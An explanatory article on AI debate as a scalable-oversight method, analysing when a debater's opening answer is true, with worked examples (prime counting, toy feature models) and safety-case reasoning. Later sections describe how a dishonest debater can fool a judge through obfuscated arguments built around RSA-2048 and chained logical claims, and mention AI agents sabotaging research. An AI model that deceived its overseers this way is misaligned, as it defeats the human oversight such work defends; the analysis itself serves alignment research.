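# Why the first debater in AI debate is expected to open with a true answer

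## The debate game and the claim about the opening answer

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, either a human or a model that imitates one, and each is rewarded only for winning. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. In their examples, a debater called Alice speaks first and another called Bob replies.

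Nobody in the scheme has the correct answer, so nobody can reward Alice directly for giving it. The proposal instead relies on a game-theoretic argument. If Bob can defeat any false answer, and Alice wants to win and plays well enough to foresee that defeat, she will open with a true answer.

### Why a judge would need a debate

Most ways of training AI rely on a person's ability to recognise good work. For simple tasks, such as labelling images, a person can show the system what to do. For somewhat harder tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot do the task but can tell a good attempt from a bad one. For still harder tasks, an attempt may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong, so something must criticise that in turn. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point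 simple enough for the person to settle.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a case close to current practice. An AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science and hands over a paper and its code. It may have computed hundreds of statistics for different subpopulations and then built the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find this hard to judge from the finished product, but a rival system that has gone through the code could point out the step where this happened. This is an example of scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems that can do more than their supervisors.

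OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the public announcement of the method, compares debate to a jury trial with expert witnesses. The jurors could not have done the experts' analysis, but they may be able to tell which expert has the better argument. Irving and colleagues also use the board game Go as an example. A novice cannot judge a single move by AlphaZero, a program of superhuman strength. But if another copy of AlphaZero replies and the two copies play to the end, the novice only has to look at the score. Because both players are strong, the score is much better evidence about the first move than it would be in a game between beginners.

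### The rules of 2018

The simplest version of the game runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names the winner.
5. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning, and one wins exactly when the other loses.

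Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to reward whichever agent "said the most useful true thing". Since the judge cannot look up what is true, the reward in practice depends on what the judge believes after reading the debate.

The last rule makes debate a zero-sum game, in which one player gains whatever the other loses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one of Google's Gemini models on debates about mathematics problems. A judge model gave eight verdicts on each debate. If six went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't affect how either side should play, because adding the same constant to every payoff leaves each player's best move the same.

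Optimal play secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player could do better by changing its own strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, any pair of optimal strategies forms a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium consists of optimal strategies. Irving and colleagues state their hopes in terms of Nash equilibria because both sides speak at once in some versions of debate, and because a model of limited capacity may play as if it could not see the whole game.

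Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, complains that the 2018 paper mentions the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it. This is a little harsh, since the 2018 paper proves a theorem about optimal play before an idealised judge. But it gives no general analysis of how a debater should choose what to state at step 2, and that choice matters more than anything else in the game.

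### What is left after training

Debates take time, but they aren't required after training. Irving and colleagues note that debates can then stop once the debaters have stated their answers, though a system could still simulate a debate privately to strengthen its answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the Gemini experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton also keep only Alice's first response at deployment and discard everything else, including Bob. They accept that Bob may lie during training. They want him to argue as hard as he can whatever the facts, like a defence attorney, because they only care whether Alice's first turn is correct and aligned.

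Beth Barnes, who had studied debate at OpenAI by having people play the debaters, put the point another way in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan. She described debates as a training signal. The idea is that a model trained for long enough to win them ends up giving correct answers, but a single debate gives no particular reason to believe its answers.

So the proposal depends on the opening answer being true. A person who uses the trained system sees no rebuttal or verdict, with no opponent to expose a false answer.

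### Alaska, Bali and the passport

Irving and colleagues introduce the claim about the opening answer with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska. Her answer is hard to assess on its own because a better destination may exist. Bob says Bali. Suppose that the debate ends there and that the judge can rank any two destinations correctly. If Alice had not named the best destination, Bob could have won by naming a better one, so Alice can win only by opening with the best destination.

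Real judges cannot rank every pair of answers correctly, so the example continues into a longer debate. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali before the passport came up, or sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service, and been wrong each time. The debate therefore ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels confident.

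Alice cannot win by changing her answer. If she drops Alaska in her second turn and proposes Hawaii, Bob should win, however good Hawaii is, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Without this rule, a debater might open with a merely plausible answer and improve it when challenged, and training would do little to make the opening answer right.

The same claim applies to a question with an objective answer. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous limit, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half, stated or implied, must also be false. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues conclude that Alice's optimal play is to give the true total at the start, because Bob then has no winning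 response.

### From refuting lies to opening with the truth

Irving and colleagues' central claim is that, in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the claim holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that training will find approximate equilibria and stay near them, and that the resulting systems will be about as strong as systems trained without safety measures. OpenAI's announcement also did not guarantee that debate would arrive at optimal play or correct statements.

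The claim about the opening answer belongs with the hope about equilibria and goes further than the central claim. The central claim is that, once a debate is under way, defending a lie is harder than refuting it. But Alice chooses her opening answer before anyone has argued, and her best choice depends on how well she can defend the true answer as well as the lie. Suppose the best available lie on some question survives in three debates out of ten, so that lying is harder than refuting the lie. If the truth is complicated and Alice can defend it successfully in only two debates out of ten, the lie is still her better opening.

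In the model that Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, every question has two possible answers, and the first debater has a winning strategy if and only if the answer it proposes is true. If both debaters know how the judge will rule and play optimally, the first debater therefore always proposes the true answer. The "if and only if" comes from the class of questions the model admits, not from findings about people who judge debates. Lechner and colleagues also warn that a winning strategy can exist without training ever finding it.

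### Who chooses the answer

Researchers use "debate" for setups that differ in who picks the answers, and readers can easily apply a result from one setup to another where it does not hold.

Under the 2018 rules, both debaters choose their own answers. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage over courtroom argument, since nobody has to lie and nobody earns reward specifically for fooling the judge. Sornwanee's model also lets each agent choose, after seeing the earlier answers, and an agent gains mainly when the human picks the answer it gave. With two agents, two possible answers and enough rounds of evidence, both agents open with the truth if it is slightly easier to support than the falsehood, even when each would slightly prefer the human to be wrong. Adding a third agent to this case makes all three open with the falsehood. If the truth is slightly harder to support, two agents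 are enough for this outcome, even when each would slightly prefer the human to be right.

In a propose-and-attack debate, Alice picks an answer and Bob argues against it. Kenton and colleagues trained Gemini this way. Li and colleagues build on the same format. In their version, Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob either contests one of them or objects that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors. The claim about the opening answer is clearest in this format, because Alice alone chooses the answer and her chance of winning depends on it.

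Some experiments resemble this arrangement but weaken the link between choosing an answer and winning. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree with the proposer, so both can win and the game is no longer zero-sum. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studies open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the same model would give without debate, and the other must oppose it. Because the model doesn't choose that answer to win, the experiment measures how often judges accept a model's ordinary mistakes, not what a model trained to win would open with.

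In an assigned-sides debate, the experimenter gives one debater the true answer and the other a false one. Neither debater chooses, so the claim about the opening answer does not apply. Irving and colleagues ran their own image experiments this way because, they argued, if the honest debater wins against any liar, honesty is the optimal strategy and an agent trained to optimal play would become honest. Winning against any liar is a demanding condition. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned debaters true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges picked the true statement 57.6% of the time after reading a debate, up from 41.3% before it. The false statement still won about 42% of the time, against debaters that had no training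 in how to win. A debater free to choose would do better with the truth on average in that experiment, but it is not possible to tell from these figures on which questions it would do better with a lie.

### A safety case that relies on the claim

The step from good play to true answers now carries weight in plans for overseeing advanced AI. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work at the UK AI Security Institute. They sketch how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage that research. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting, and theirs has four parts:

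- Training has brought the agent to an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
- At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Further training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting upwards.
- The setting is one where that many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so their claim about the opening answer concerns its truth, not the debater's sincerity. Their equilibrium is between policies, where a policy is a model's whole way of playing across all questions. At an exact equilibrium, neither debater could raise its expected reward by switching to another policy. Training can reach only an approximate equilibrium, so they weaken the claim to allow some false answers and try to bound how many.

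Nobody can check the agent's answers against the truth, so the sketch argues indirectly that they are correct. Buhl and colleagues imagine a process, M, far too large to run, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge rule on each line of argument. A developer would have to show that equilibrium play in the debate game gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M is right on most tasks, even with small perturbations. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. They do not know how to guarantee that a model in training is not withholding winning moves, and they expect getting sufficiently reliable human judgments to be among the hardest parts.

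## The argument step by step, and the premise it leaves out

A player choosing a first move can work out how the game would go after each option and pick the one that ends best. Game theorists call this backward induction because the reasoning starts at the last move and works back to the first. The claim that Alice opens with the truth applies this method to debate, for example to a propose-and-attack debate, in which only Alice chooses an answer.

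### Working back from the verdict

The argument works backward from the judge's verdict. The debater who speaks last will make a statement that wins, if one exists. The other debater, speaking a turn earlier, can foresee this and chooses accordingly. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the moment just after Alice has stated her answer, *a*. Let v(*a*), the value of the answer, be her chance of winning from there if both debaters play optimally. Alice opens with an answer that has the highest value.

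To defeat an answer is to have a way of arguing against it that wins whatever the other side replies. The argument for truth then has two premises:

1. Bob can defeat every false answer, so v(*a*) = 0 whenever *a* is false.
2. Alice plays optimally, so she opens with an answer whose value is at least as high as any other.

The argument's premises don't imply its conclusion, that Alice opens with a true answer. Suppose a question has one true answer and two false ones. Bob can defeat the false ones, so they are worth 0 to Alice. If the true one is worth 1, she will choose it, but the premises don't guarantee that it is. If Bob can defeat the true answer too, all three are worth 0 and Alice loses whatever she says. Every opening is then optimal, including the two false ones.

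The missing premise is that Bob cannot defeat every true answer. Complexity theorists call this kind of condition completeness, and the first premise soundness. If both hold, at least one true answer is worth more than 0 and every false answer is worth 0, so Alice's best opening is a true answer.

Soundness alone still guarantees that if both sides play optimally and Alice wins, her answer is true, so a person who saw the verdicts could discard every answer that lost. But the proposal is to stop holding debates after training, so there would be no verdicts.

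Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That doesn't supply the missing premise either, because it doesn't cover debates in which Bob attacks a correct answer.

### How a true answer can lose

Under the 2018 rules both debaters choose answers, so the value of the game depends on the pair they choose. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) therefore split the game into two stages. They first work out who would win the argument for each pair of answers, and by how much. Choosing an answer then becomes a one-shot game with those results as the payoffs. If a true answer beats every false one, a debater loses nothing by choosing it. Otherwise, the argument has the same gap as before.

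Their toy model shows how this can happen without anyone making a false statement. The world is a long list of features, and debaters can only reveal the true value of one feature at a time. The judge updates perfectly on each revealed value, but accepts only a fixed number from each side and doesn't consider why the debaters chose those features. Each debater's answer is a number between 0 and 1, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

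Suppose the question is whether ten particular features are all present, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The judge initially gives each feature an independent 50% chance of being present. All ten are in fact present, so the true answer is 1. Each debater has three turns. The debater arguing for 1 reveals three of the ten features, and the opponent reveals three irrelevant ones. Seven features remain unknown, so the judge puts the probability that all ten are present at (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, and the answer 0 wins easily. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

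A second example asks whether the number of features present, out of four, is odd. With only three turns, one debater cannot reveal all four, and the opponent can leave the last one hidden. One hidden feature is enough to keep the judge at exactly 1/2, so the only optimal answer is 1/2, even though the true answer is always 0 or 1. In this model, optimal play gives the true answer if the debate is long enough for either debater alone to reveal every relevant feature. Real questions rarely come with a list of relevant features, so it's hard to know how long would be long enough.

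### Why every answer either wins or loses

So far v(*a*) could have been any probability. It must be 0 or 1 in a game where two players take turns, with no chance and no hidden moves, and one of them always wins within a limited number of moves. A debate with a length limit and a perfectly predictable judge is such a game.

We can label each finished debate with its winner and then work backwards one turn at a time. If it is Alice's turn and at least one of her possible statements leads to a position labelled "Alice", we label the current position "Alice". If all of them lead to positions labelled "Bob", we label it "Bob". Bob's turns follow the same rule with the names swapped. Since the number of positions is finite, every position eventually gets a label, including the one that follows each possible opening answer. The label shows which player can force a win from that position.

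Textbooks call this result Zermelo's theorem, after Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. The name is somewhat misleading. Schwalbe and Walker found in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997) that Zermelo didn't use backward induction and was more interested in how many moves a player in a winning position needs to force the win. They credit László Kalmár with a clear statement of the modern theorem in the late 1920s. In Kalmár's version, each position is a win for one player, a win for the other, or a draw, meaning that both can avoid losing.

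The missing premise is easier to establish when the debate cannot end in a draw. Alice can then force a win with any answer that Bob cannot defeat, so it is enough to show that there is at least one true answer Bob cannot refute.

This link no longer holds if the judge may declare a draw, worth half a win to each side. Even if Alice can never win with a false answer and Bob can never beat the true one, every answer might still lead to a draw, in which case Alice has no reason to prefer the truth. To restore the argument, either false answers must lose outright or the true answer must win outright.

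The labels also aren't guaranteed to match the truth, because they all derive from the judge's verdicts. A judge who always ruled for the debater with the longer speeches would still give every answer a definite label.

### The 2018 theorem and its judge

Irving and colleagues connect optimal play with truth in their Theorem 1, which assumes an idealised judge. The theorem covers PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. For any such problem, one can design a judge for which optimal play in a debate gives the right answer, with the judge's running time and the debate's length subject to the same kind of limit. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an enormous number of steps, provided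 that a description of its state stays small.

The proof is short because it uses the standard fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that…", ending in a quick test, H, which outputs 1 or 0. In the debate, Alice chooses each x that follows "there is", Bob chooses each x that follows "for every", and H is the judge. The statement is true exactly when Alice can make H output 1 whatever Bob chooses.

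Alice always argues for "yes" in this proof, but the claim about openings follows if she can choose which side to play. If the correct answer is "yes", the "yes" side can force a win. If it is "no", the "yes" side can't force a win, so the "no" side can, because there are no draws. A correct opening is therefore certain to win, and an incorrect one to lose, which gives both soundness and completeness.

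The argument depends heavily on the judge, H, a function that gives a verdict for every possible transcript, including those in which a debater repeats the question, types gibberish or says nothing of substance. H can only rule for one debater or the other, so it implicitly includes a default verdict for debates in which neither side has shown anything. Suppose a two-move game in which Alice offers a solution and Bob replies with an alleged flaw. If her solution wins against every reply, H must rule for her even when Bob's reply is irrelevant.

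*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) states such a default explicitly. Alice carries out a long computation step by step, and Bob may stop her at a step he disputes, which the judge then checks. If Bob never stops her, the judge accepts her result.

In Theorem 1, the designer can also build the judge to suit the problem, which isn't possible with human judges. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem only as an analogy, because they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

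### Counting the primes up to 16

In the prime-counting debate, suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split the range into halves and give a count for each. The judge can check that the two counts add up to seven, and Bob then picks which half she has to split again.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob's choice |
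|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge now only has to test whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, such as by claiming five primes between 1 and 8, but Bob would then have chosen that half. Two correct counts cannot add up to an incorrect total, so whenever her count for a range is wrong, her count for at least one of its halves is wrong too, at every split down to a single number. So v(7) = 0, and the same reasoning gives 0 for every total except 6.

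Now suppose Alice opens with 6 and correctly splits it into four primes in the lower half and two in the upper. Bob can steer the debate to any of the sixteen numbers, but Alice's claim about each one is true, so he has no winning reply and v(6) = 1. Completeness holds in this game because a true total breaks down into true counts for smaller ranges, and Alice can state all of them.

A true opening answer can still lose if Alice defends it badly. If she says 6 but splits it into five and one, Bob takes the lower half and wins. A loss therefore doesn't prove that her answer was false. The value of an answer is the result it gets with the best available defence.

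The judge checks four additions and one number instead of sixteen numbers. The saving grows quickly, and for all numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a thousand splits are enough. But Bob has to know which half is wrong each time, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. So a winning reply can exist in the game even though no real debater could find it.

### When the verdict is partly a matter of chance

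Human judges are not perfectly predictable, and some protocols involve random choices, so an opening answer's chance of winning under optimal play can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The two conditions therefore need thresholds, c and s. On every question, some true answer must win with probability at least c, and no false answer may win with probability greater than s. If c is greater than s, the best opening is true on every question.

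In the prime-counting game, c is 1 and s is 0. In the earlier example, a lie survives three debates in ten and a complicated truth survives only two, so c is 0.2, s is 0.3, and Alice does better by lying.

The definition in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires c to be above 1/2 and s below it, which is stricter than c > s. For problems in which human judgments vary at random, they prove that a protocol reaches c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, provided the final result isn't too sensitive to those judgments. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between c and s. If a true answer wins each debate with probability 3/5, it wins the majority of 101 independent debates about 98% of the time.

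The claim about openings needs only c > s, because Alice compares her own options with each other. If the truth wins 30% of debates and lies win 10%, she should still tell the truth, although she will usually lose. Taking a majority vote over many debates would do harm in that case, because both answers would lose almost every vote and the difference between them would nearly vanish. The designer would instead have to set the share of debates an answer must win somewhere between 10% and 30%.

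Any gap is large enough for a perfect player, but trained systems play imperfectly, so the size of the gap matters. Suppose training brings Alice's win rate to within α of the best she could achieve against an optimal Bob. Each false opening lowers her chance of winning by at least c − s, so she opens falsely on at most α/(c − s) of the questions. If α is one percentage point and the gap is 0.2, she gives false answers on at most 5% of questions. If the gap is 1/64, the bound rises to 64%, which is too weak to be of much use.

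A gap of 1/64 is plausible. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice defends a modelling assumption by claiming that two-thirds of the published papers support it, although a majority would be enough. If no majority supports it, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support. Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding one of these. If her claim about each paper rests on a similar breakdown, and those claims do too, he has to follow the error through three levels. His chance may then be as low as (1/4)³ = 1/64, so s may be as high as 63/64. A true answer with a suitable breakdown is certain to win, so c is 1.

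Repeating the debate also helps. If Alice must win 300 debates in a row, she still always succeeds with a true answer, but succeeds less than 1% of the time with a false one.

Without a limit on how fragile Alice's argument may be, the gap can be far smaller. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) considers a Bob who picks at random among q smaller claims at each of d levels, which makes the gap 1/q^d. With 99 claims and three levels, Bob would need close to a million debates, on average, to catch one error. The argument about openings still holds in theory, but the debates would provide almost no training signal.

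### What happens when completeness fails

Limiting fragile arguments makes a protocol less complete, because an honest debater with a true answer can lose. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, Bob also wins if he shows that a breakdown is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support Alice's assumption. Her answer "yes" is true, but one mistaken paper would overturn it. If she reports the 50 honestly, Bob objects and she loses.

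Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a similar loss in their 2025 protocol. They say the protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe, because an honest Bob can still win on average against false arguments. This is reasonable if safety means not accepting false answers, but it gives less reason to expect Alice to open with a true one.

Suppose the sensitivity limit is 4, as in the example with two-thirds of the papers, and the judge checks the chosen paper directly. Alice can get past the objection by exaggerating. If she answers "yes" and claims 66 supporting papers, 16 of those claims are false, and a Bob who samples at random misses them 50 times in 66, or about 76% of the time. If she answers "no" and claims that 66 papers fail to support the assumption, 17 of those claims are false, and she survives about 74% of the time. The true answer, "yes", therefore wins less than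 two percentage points more often, and Alice has to lie to defend either answer. If Bob could recognise the false claims, he would beat both defences, and both answers would be worth 0.

A developer could notice such failures by tracking Alice's average reward. For the 2025 protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on this reward that falls as her share of wrong answers rises, as long as Bob responds well. If her reward settled below the level expected of honest play, the developer would know that something had gone wrong, but not on which questions.

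### What a Nash equilibrium rules out

In a Nash equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. Kovařík and Carey count a debate as promoting truth only if every equilibrium leads to a true answer, since nobody can choose which equilibrium training will reach. When c exceeds s, propose-and-attack debate meets this condition for the opening answer.

The proof uses the fact that all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give Alice the same expected result, V. This is the value of her best opening, so it is at least c. Her strategy in any equilibrium must also guarantee her at least V on average against every possible Bob, not only the one she faces. Suppose she sometimes opens with a false answer. An optimal Bob would hold her expected result to at most s after a false opening and at most V after any other, so her average would fall below V.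 Therefore, no Nash equilibrium contains a false opening.

Bob's equilibrium strategy is much less satisfactory, because it need not catch false answers. In the prime-counting game, suppose Alice opens with the correct answer, 6, and splits it correctly, while Bob always picks the lower half without looking at her numbers. Alice wins every time, and because 6 has no refutation, Bob cannot do better by switching strategies. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though Bob would miss the error if Alice claimed 7 and put the extra prime in the upper half. It would still be an equilibrium if Bob never refuted anything.

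Nobody lies in this equilibrium, and Bob has not learned to refute false answers. Alice would therefore do no worse by giving one, so her reward does not deter her from lying. If she did lie, the pair would no longer be in equilibrium, because Bob could then gain by learning to refute her.

Bob can ignore lies completely only when the truth is certain to win. If the truth wins 90% of the time, he has to keep lies from winning more often than that, because otherwise Alice would have a reason to switch to a lie. But he only has to hold lies to 90%, even if he is capable of holding them to 10%.

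Game theorists rule out idle threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both players play optimally from every position, including positions that the game never reaches. Bob must then be ready to refute 7 even if Alice always says 6. Backward induction finds such strategies because it works out the best move in every position before anyone plays. Training, by contrast, improves Bob mostly in the positions he meets, and an honest Alice never takes him to the positions where he would practise refuting lies.

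Irving and colleagues foresaw a cycle as the likely result. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once honest, they forget how to point out lies, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Irving and colleagues note that training against a pool of opponents saved from earlier stages sometimes prevents such cycles but isn't guaranteed to.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the threat into the equilibrium they aim for in the 2025 protocol. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds. Under their definition, Bob's response must be close to the best possible against every strategy Alice might commit to, including the dishonest ones she rejects. They recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from debates against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

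Li and colleagues aim for a stronger result, which they describe as honesty being a dominant strategy for both debaters. In the textbook sense, a dominant strategy is the best reply to anything the opponent might do. For Alice, honestly defending a true answer with a suitable breakdown meets this standard, since it always wins. Bob's random sampling in a single debate does not meet it, because if Alice always hid her error in the first paper on the list, he would do better to check that paper every time than to catch her one time in four. But random sampling guarantees him that chance whatever Alice does, and with enough repetitions he is nearly certain to defeat any false answer.

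That guarantee makes Bob's forgetfulness less of a problem. His sampling rule depends only on the values Alice claims and how they combine, so he doesn't need to know which claims are false. In principle, a developer could run the rule as ordinary code instead of training a model to follow it, and Bob would then keep the ability to catch a lie however long Alice stayed honest.

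## What it takes for a false answer to be defeated

The argument's first premise is that Bob can defeat every false answer. For this to be true, a refutation has to exist, Bob has to find it in the time he has, and the judge has to accept it. If the players are perfect, these conditions are equivalent, because a perfect Bob finds every winning line of argument, and a line wins only if the judge accepts it. With real debaters and judges, one condition can hold while another fails.

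### Whether a refutation exists

A refutation can be a rule that a debater follows, rather than a single remark. In the prime-counting debate, Bob's rule is to pick a half with a wrong count every time. But the false answer must have some fault that a person could eventually see. If nobody could explain the fault, Bob would have nothing to show the judge, however clever he was.

Abram Demski, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, states an assumption that rules out such answers. He starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that there are no "indescribable hellworlds", meaning that if an option is terrible by a person's own values, it is always possible to explain why to them. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. He thinks the hypothesis is neither clearly true nor clearly false, but finds it hard to say what violating our values would mean if nobody could ever explain the violation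 to us.

This isn't enough for debate, because an AI trained to attack proposals could invent convincing objections to good ones. Demski therefore also assumes that defeaters have defeaters. If an objection is bad, someone could explain what is wrong with it, and the same goes for bad replies to objections, at any depth. In his example, a person asks what to do with $100 and one AI suggests buying a kitten. A second AI objects that the person may have to move somewhere that bans pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten.

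Each of these replies may change the judge's mind. The assumption is that every bad argument has a defeater, but this doesn't rule out convincing replies to good arguments. If every argument has a convincing reply, whoever speaks last wins, as Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments on Demski's essay. He argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can then make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing the players see distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Honesty wins if the debaters reach an honest argument with no convincing reply before the debate ends.

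### When the judge already believes the falsehood

Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by their prior beliefs instead of its logic. Debate may make this bias harder to overcome, because Bob can follow only one line of argument, and it may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

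If nothing Bob says can shift the judge, Alice scores 1 for the popular falsehood and 0 for the truth. Her best opening is then the falsehood, and better training makes her choose it more reliably. For this reason, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). Debates may be unbiased if the judge corrects a bias once someone points it out, but they may be more biased than the judge if the judge welcomes support for the bias. Irving and Askell expect debate to work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it, though they call this only an intuition.

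As remedies, Irving and colleagues suggest that developers could give more weight to better judges, train judges, change their instructions, or avoid questions that people judge badly. Some psychological evidence could guide these choices. In 1997, for example, Stanovich and West partly predicted people's belief bias from their cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

Another suggestion is to take a majority vote among several judges, but this only removes errors that differ from judge to judge. If each judge is more likely than not to side with a popular falsehood, a majority vote makes the falsehood more likely to win.

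A judge's ignorance may do less harm than a judge's bias. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof in category theory, a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Both debaters agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. The judge can see that she is wrong without knowing what the technical terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, because the judge could also accept a step that only looks logical.

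### Flaws that neither debater can find

Demski suspected that a clever enough adversary could find a convincing reply to any claim, but that honest replies might be much easier to find. Experience with people playing the debaters suggests that the honest reply is sometimes the harder one to find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated argument problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, so they know the argument fails somewhere, but neither knows where. The argument is also too large for Bob to have much chance of finding the flaw by luck.

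Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that was published as a factoring challenge. A computer can quickly show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

Suppose Alice opens by saying that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
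2. It has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

Bob knows from the test that at least one of these claims is false. If he attacks the first, Alice splits the range below X in two and makes the same pair of claims about the halves. Unless Bob can factor RSA-2048, he can only guess which range contains a factor. The search only has to go up to the square root, because every composite number has a factor no larger than that, but narrowing even this range to a single number takes about a thousand halvings. Bob would have to guess correctly almost every time.

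A refutation exists, and any judge who can do long division would accept it, so the false answer "prime" is worth 0 with perfect players. But if Bob cannot factor the number and the judge accepts arguments in which nobody has found a flaw, "prime" is worth almost exactly 1. The true answer, "composite", is also worth 1 because Alice can defend it with a proof that the test works, so she has no reason to prefer it to "prime".

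The judge could instead reject long arguments that Bob says contain a flaw he can't locate. But a dishonest Bob can say the same about Alice's proof when she opens with the truth. Barnes and Christiano stress how alike the two situations look. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If the judge can't tell them apart, both arguments get the same verdict and have the same value.

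Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that testing a number for primality is easy and factoring it is hard, so failing to find a mistake is much stronger evidence in one argument than in the other. Their construction in formal logic is harder to dismiss.

Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true as far as either debater can tell, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the conditional is false. If A is false, the conditional is true, because formal logic counts any conditional with a false first part as true.

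She can now split each claim again, using new statements B and C that are also even bets. In place of A she asserts "B ⇒ A" and "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A", where the arrow means "if… then". Together these imply A. She treats "A ⇒ F" the same way, using C. Of the resulting four claims, exactly one is false:

| Truth of A | Truth of the new statement | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
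| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Neither debater knows which row describes the world, so each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and after twenty there are more than a million, but still only one is false. Alice doesn't have to write them all out, because she only splits the claim that Bob has just attacked. She also doesn't have to hide which claim is the false one, because she doesn't know.

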